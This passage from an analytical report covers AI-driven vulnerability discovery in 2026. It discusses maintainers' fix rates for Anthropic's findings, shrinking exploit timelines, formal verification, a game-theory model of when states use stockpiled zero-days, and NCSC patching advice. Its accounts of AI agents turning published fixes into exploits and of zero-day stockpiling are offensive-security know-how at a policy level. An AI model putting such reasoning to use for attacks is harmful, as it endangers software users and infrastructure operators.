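| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without an outside review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
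| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, but this slightly understates their response because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, 61 percent of the 1,596 would still have had no recorded fix more than five months later, past the 90 days after which Anthropic normally publishes a flaw. Some of the remaining reports will be duplicates or bugs that maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes.

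VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two counts differ because the lower one covers flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the higher one covers every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher count better measures whether the software has become safer.

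Cornelißen also points out that outside firms reviewed only 6,376 of the findings, about 17 percent of the total, and that 94.2 percent of those were confirmed as real.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and it doubts that they are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. It may be right, but attackers would also rarely exploit these flaws if defenders had found and fixed them first, so the low number doesn't show that the search was pointless.

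### Who does the fixing

Companies that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Businesses using Claude Security, another Anthropic tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, using the publicly available model Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these businesses repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

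Those volunteers were already short of time. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the work of checking reports and fixing flaws in JavaScript software. Gascón also reports that the security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. The team still published 34 vulnerabilities that September, its highest monthly total.

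Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the reports that have waited longest.

Poor reports add to maintainers' workload. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program that many products use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. Since 26 October, they have required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, because of what they called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves work, but if a flaw turns out to be more serious than the reporter thought, it will already be public.

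Human checking remains the bottleneck, so Anthropic now scans open-source projects for free on request, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This helps projects that have people ready to check the results, but it moves some of the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every finding and supplies evidence before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. He is judging his own project, but the result suggests that a few careful reports can be more useful than a large volume of reports.

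AI can also write the fixes, as the automated systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did for most of the zero-days they found. Their success rate isn't comparable with Glasswing's 12 percent, because a maintainer still has to check that such a fix doesn't break anything and then release it. Anthropic has since set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to automate patching, according to the news site TNW (2026). The credits pay for the use of AI models, but the shortage is of maintainers' time.

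Even so, much more software is getting fixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Linux has many paid developers, so it is a poor guide to what a small project can do.

### How long users have to install a fix

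Once a fix is released, attackers try to work out how to exploit the flaw before users install it. By long-standing convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner, to give users time to update.

AI makes this secrecy less useful. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects can hardly avoid leaving such clues, since anyone can read their code changes. The exploit_agent system has already turned published fixes into working exploits.

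The time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks has already fallen to days and could fall to hours, according to the NCSC's assessment of AI threats up to 2027, as reported in City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. The NCSC wrote this in 2025, before models could routinely write difficult exploits, so a gap of hours now looks like a reasonable assumption for many flaws.

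Who suffers most from this change is less obvious. Suppose attackers used to need five days to produce an exploit and now need five hours:

| Time the company takes to install a fix | Exposed before | Exposed now |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 55 days | Nearly 60 days |
| 3 days | Not at all | About 2 days and 19 hours |
| 4 hours | Not at all | Not at all |

Faster exploits hardly change the exposure of a company that takes two months to update, because it was already exposed for most of that time. They make the largest difference to a fairly careful company that updates within three days. Slow companies still have reason to worry, because cheaper attacks mean more attackers may try to use the same long delay.

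Older data suggest that such delays are common. A 2012 study found that about 30 percent of published vulnerabilities still had no patch to install a month later. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) uses the PHP flaws of October 2026 to argue that shared software needs continuing investment, because releasing a fix is only the first step.

No large rise in attacks has followed so far. In November, experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. The August jump in Google's count of exploited zero-days is slightly at odds with this, but that was a single month. Attackers may also need time to adopt the new tools, so the lack of a large rise is encouraging but not strong evidence that defenders have won.

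### Removing whole classes of flaw

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time may never end. Defenders could escape the race by making certain flaws impossible.

Memory errors are the most promising target. They occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, or keeps using memory after giving it up. They make up roughly two-thirds of the vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard. That share may partly reflect what the models searched for, because a memory error often causes a crash that software can confirm. Some programming languages prevent most memory errors, but rewriting old software in those languages is slow and can introduce other mistakes.

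A machine-checked proof can rule out a class of flaw in existing code for every input within the proof's assumptions, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote formal verification proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take people years. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. If AI continues to reduce the work involved, defenders will gain an advantage that attackers can't easily match, because attackers can't find a flaw that doesn't exist, however hard they search.

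The 123 libraries are "secure" only in a narrow sense. For one RISC-V library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. Proofs about memory also would not have helped the Taiwanese agencies, because the attackers there exploited weak passwords and badly configured systems.

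### When would a state use a flaw it has stockpiled?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces sometimes keep a zero-day secret to use later. Using it may reveal it, but waiting gives the software's maker time to find it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically, and the model also helps predict how AI will affect the choice.

The model uses five quantities:

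- *s* is how much the attacker would gain by using the flaw today.
- *P*, or persistence, is the chance that the flaw will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
- *S*, or stealth, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it.
- *w* is the discount on future gains. At *w* = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.
- *V* is the value of having a working flaw, taking all its possible future uses into account.

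Using the flaw now is worth *s* + *wSV*, which is today's gain plus the discounted chance of using it again. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should therefore use the flaw when today's gain is at least

*T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

Axelrod and Iliev don't print this formula for the threshold, but it follows from their equation for the value of the flaw:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)) × *wPV*.

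Here *G* is the average gain when the attacker uses the flaw. The value and the threshold depend on each other, so the two equations have to be solved together. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with rolls of a die. The table instead assumes that each year's possible gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with *w* = 0.9.

| Chance of surviving if unused (*P*) | Chance of surviving if used (*S*) | Threshold for use (*T*) | Chance of use in a given year | Value to the attacker (*V*) |
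|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 81% | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 74% | 0.59 |

Cutting *P* from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.19. A state that expects others to soon find a flaw it has found has less reason to save the flaw for a crisis, and will use it for smaller gains. Axelrod and Iliev reached the same conclusion about the growing trade in zero-days, because flaws stay secret for less time when more people are searching for them.

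They suggest Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, as an example. It relied on four zero-days, so the chance that all of them would remain usable was probably low. Its designers had also hidden it well, and the stakes were high. The model predicts that an attacker would use such a weapon immediately.

AI has very likely reduced persistence. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years. In the Glasswing ledger, about 1,650 findings are marked "duplicate", which is 4.4 percent of all the findings but about 17 percent of the roughly 9,600 that Anthropic had sent to a security firm or directly to a maintainer. The comparison is loose, because the ledger covers different software and a duplicate could be a flaw that somebody had reported before Claude found it. But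 it suggests that secret flaws in popular software now don't last as long.

Using a flaw earlier does not necessarily mean doing more harm. When *P* falls to 0.6, the attacker uses the flaw more readily, but its value to the attacker falls by about 13 percent. Better detection lowers *S*, which reduces the flaw's value further, as the bottom row shows, and makes the attacker a little more patient. Faster discovery may therefore bring a burst of attacks from old stockpiles while making each stockpiled flaw worth less.

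The model has only one decision-maker, so it leaves out retaliation and the possibility that the attacker can use AI to find replacement flaws. It also applies less to ordinary criminals. If stolen card numbers are worth about the same this year as next, the best policy is to use the flaw at once.

### Disclosure before the fixes are in place

In December 2026, AI companies faced this problem as defenders. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

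A flaw in one program usually needs one patch, but a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm can affect every product that uses it, and the makers and owners of those products may all have to switch to another algorithm. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027, so even two of the best-equipped companies in the world expected to need months.

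The companies told the US government first, named no affected algorithms publicly and withheld their methods. The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Neither the companies nor the agency saw an immediate threat to the public. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard.

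The announcement gave organisations a reason to start switching, but rivals also learned from it that there were weaknesses to find. Staying silent would have been risky too, because two companies had found weaknesses separately, and a third group might well do the same and keep them secret. Announcing the problem while withholding the method seems the best available choice, provided that organisations use the time to switch.

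Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests that a spy agency would have little reason to save this kind of weakness for later if it let the agency decrypt copied internet traffic. The decryption would happen on the agency's own computers and leave nothing in the victim's telemetry. Using the weakness would then be hardly more likely to expose it than leaving it unused, so *S* would be close to *P* and the threshold close to zero. Because of the companies' secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether these weaknesses work that way.

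### Who can follow the NCSC's advice

The NCSC's warning of 1 December told British organisations what to do about attacks like Astra's on Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises its priorities:

- Remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it, and put many of the others behind a login service or a company VPN, which gives approved users a private connection.
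- Patch whatever remains exposed "within hours (rather than days)", and watch it continuously for signs of a break-in.
- Replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that the organisation can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, or else require a second proof of identity. Keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

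The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It did not treat the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and it thought the attacks would probably be detectable. It also said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

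None of this advice requires AI, and most of it is old. Removing a server from the internet protects it against zero-days as well as known flaws, because outside attackers can't exploit a server they can't reach. This makes it a better first step than buying a defensive model, particularly since Chismon says agentic defence is not yet ready to rely on.

Many organisations will still struggle to install updates quickly. A hospital can't always install an update within hours on a machine that is keeping a patient alive. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes earlier NCSC guidance that recommends updating by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems. The guidance also notes that some old systems no longer get updates. Their owners have to replace them or pay to bring them back into support, which can take years and a lot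 of money.

The advice to patch within hours also conflicts with Chismon's warning about mistakes. A company that installs every update immediately will occasionally install a faulty one. For most internet-facing servers, the risk of a short outage is probably now smaller than the risk of waiting, but the operators of a factory or power station could reasonably choose to wait and rely more on keeping the system disconnected.

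The hearing-aid company could turn on automatic updates, close forgotten accounts and give its staff passkeys in a week or two. Its main weakness, a remote-work server that has to be reachable from the internet, would be harder to remove. If the server's maker releases a fix on a Friday evening and the server can't update itself, somebody has to be on call to install it. A company of 400 people may have nobody on call, though it could pay an outside firm to do the job.

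In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. The evidence from 2026 fits this well. AI probably already favours the defender at Mozilla, which can search its own code, fix hundreds of flaws in one release and update users' software automatically, whereas it probably favours the attacker at the hearing-aid company, which didn't write its software and isn't protected by a fix until someone installs it.
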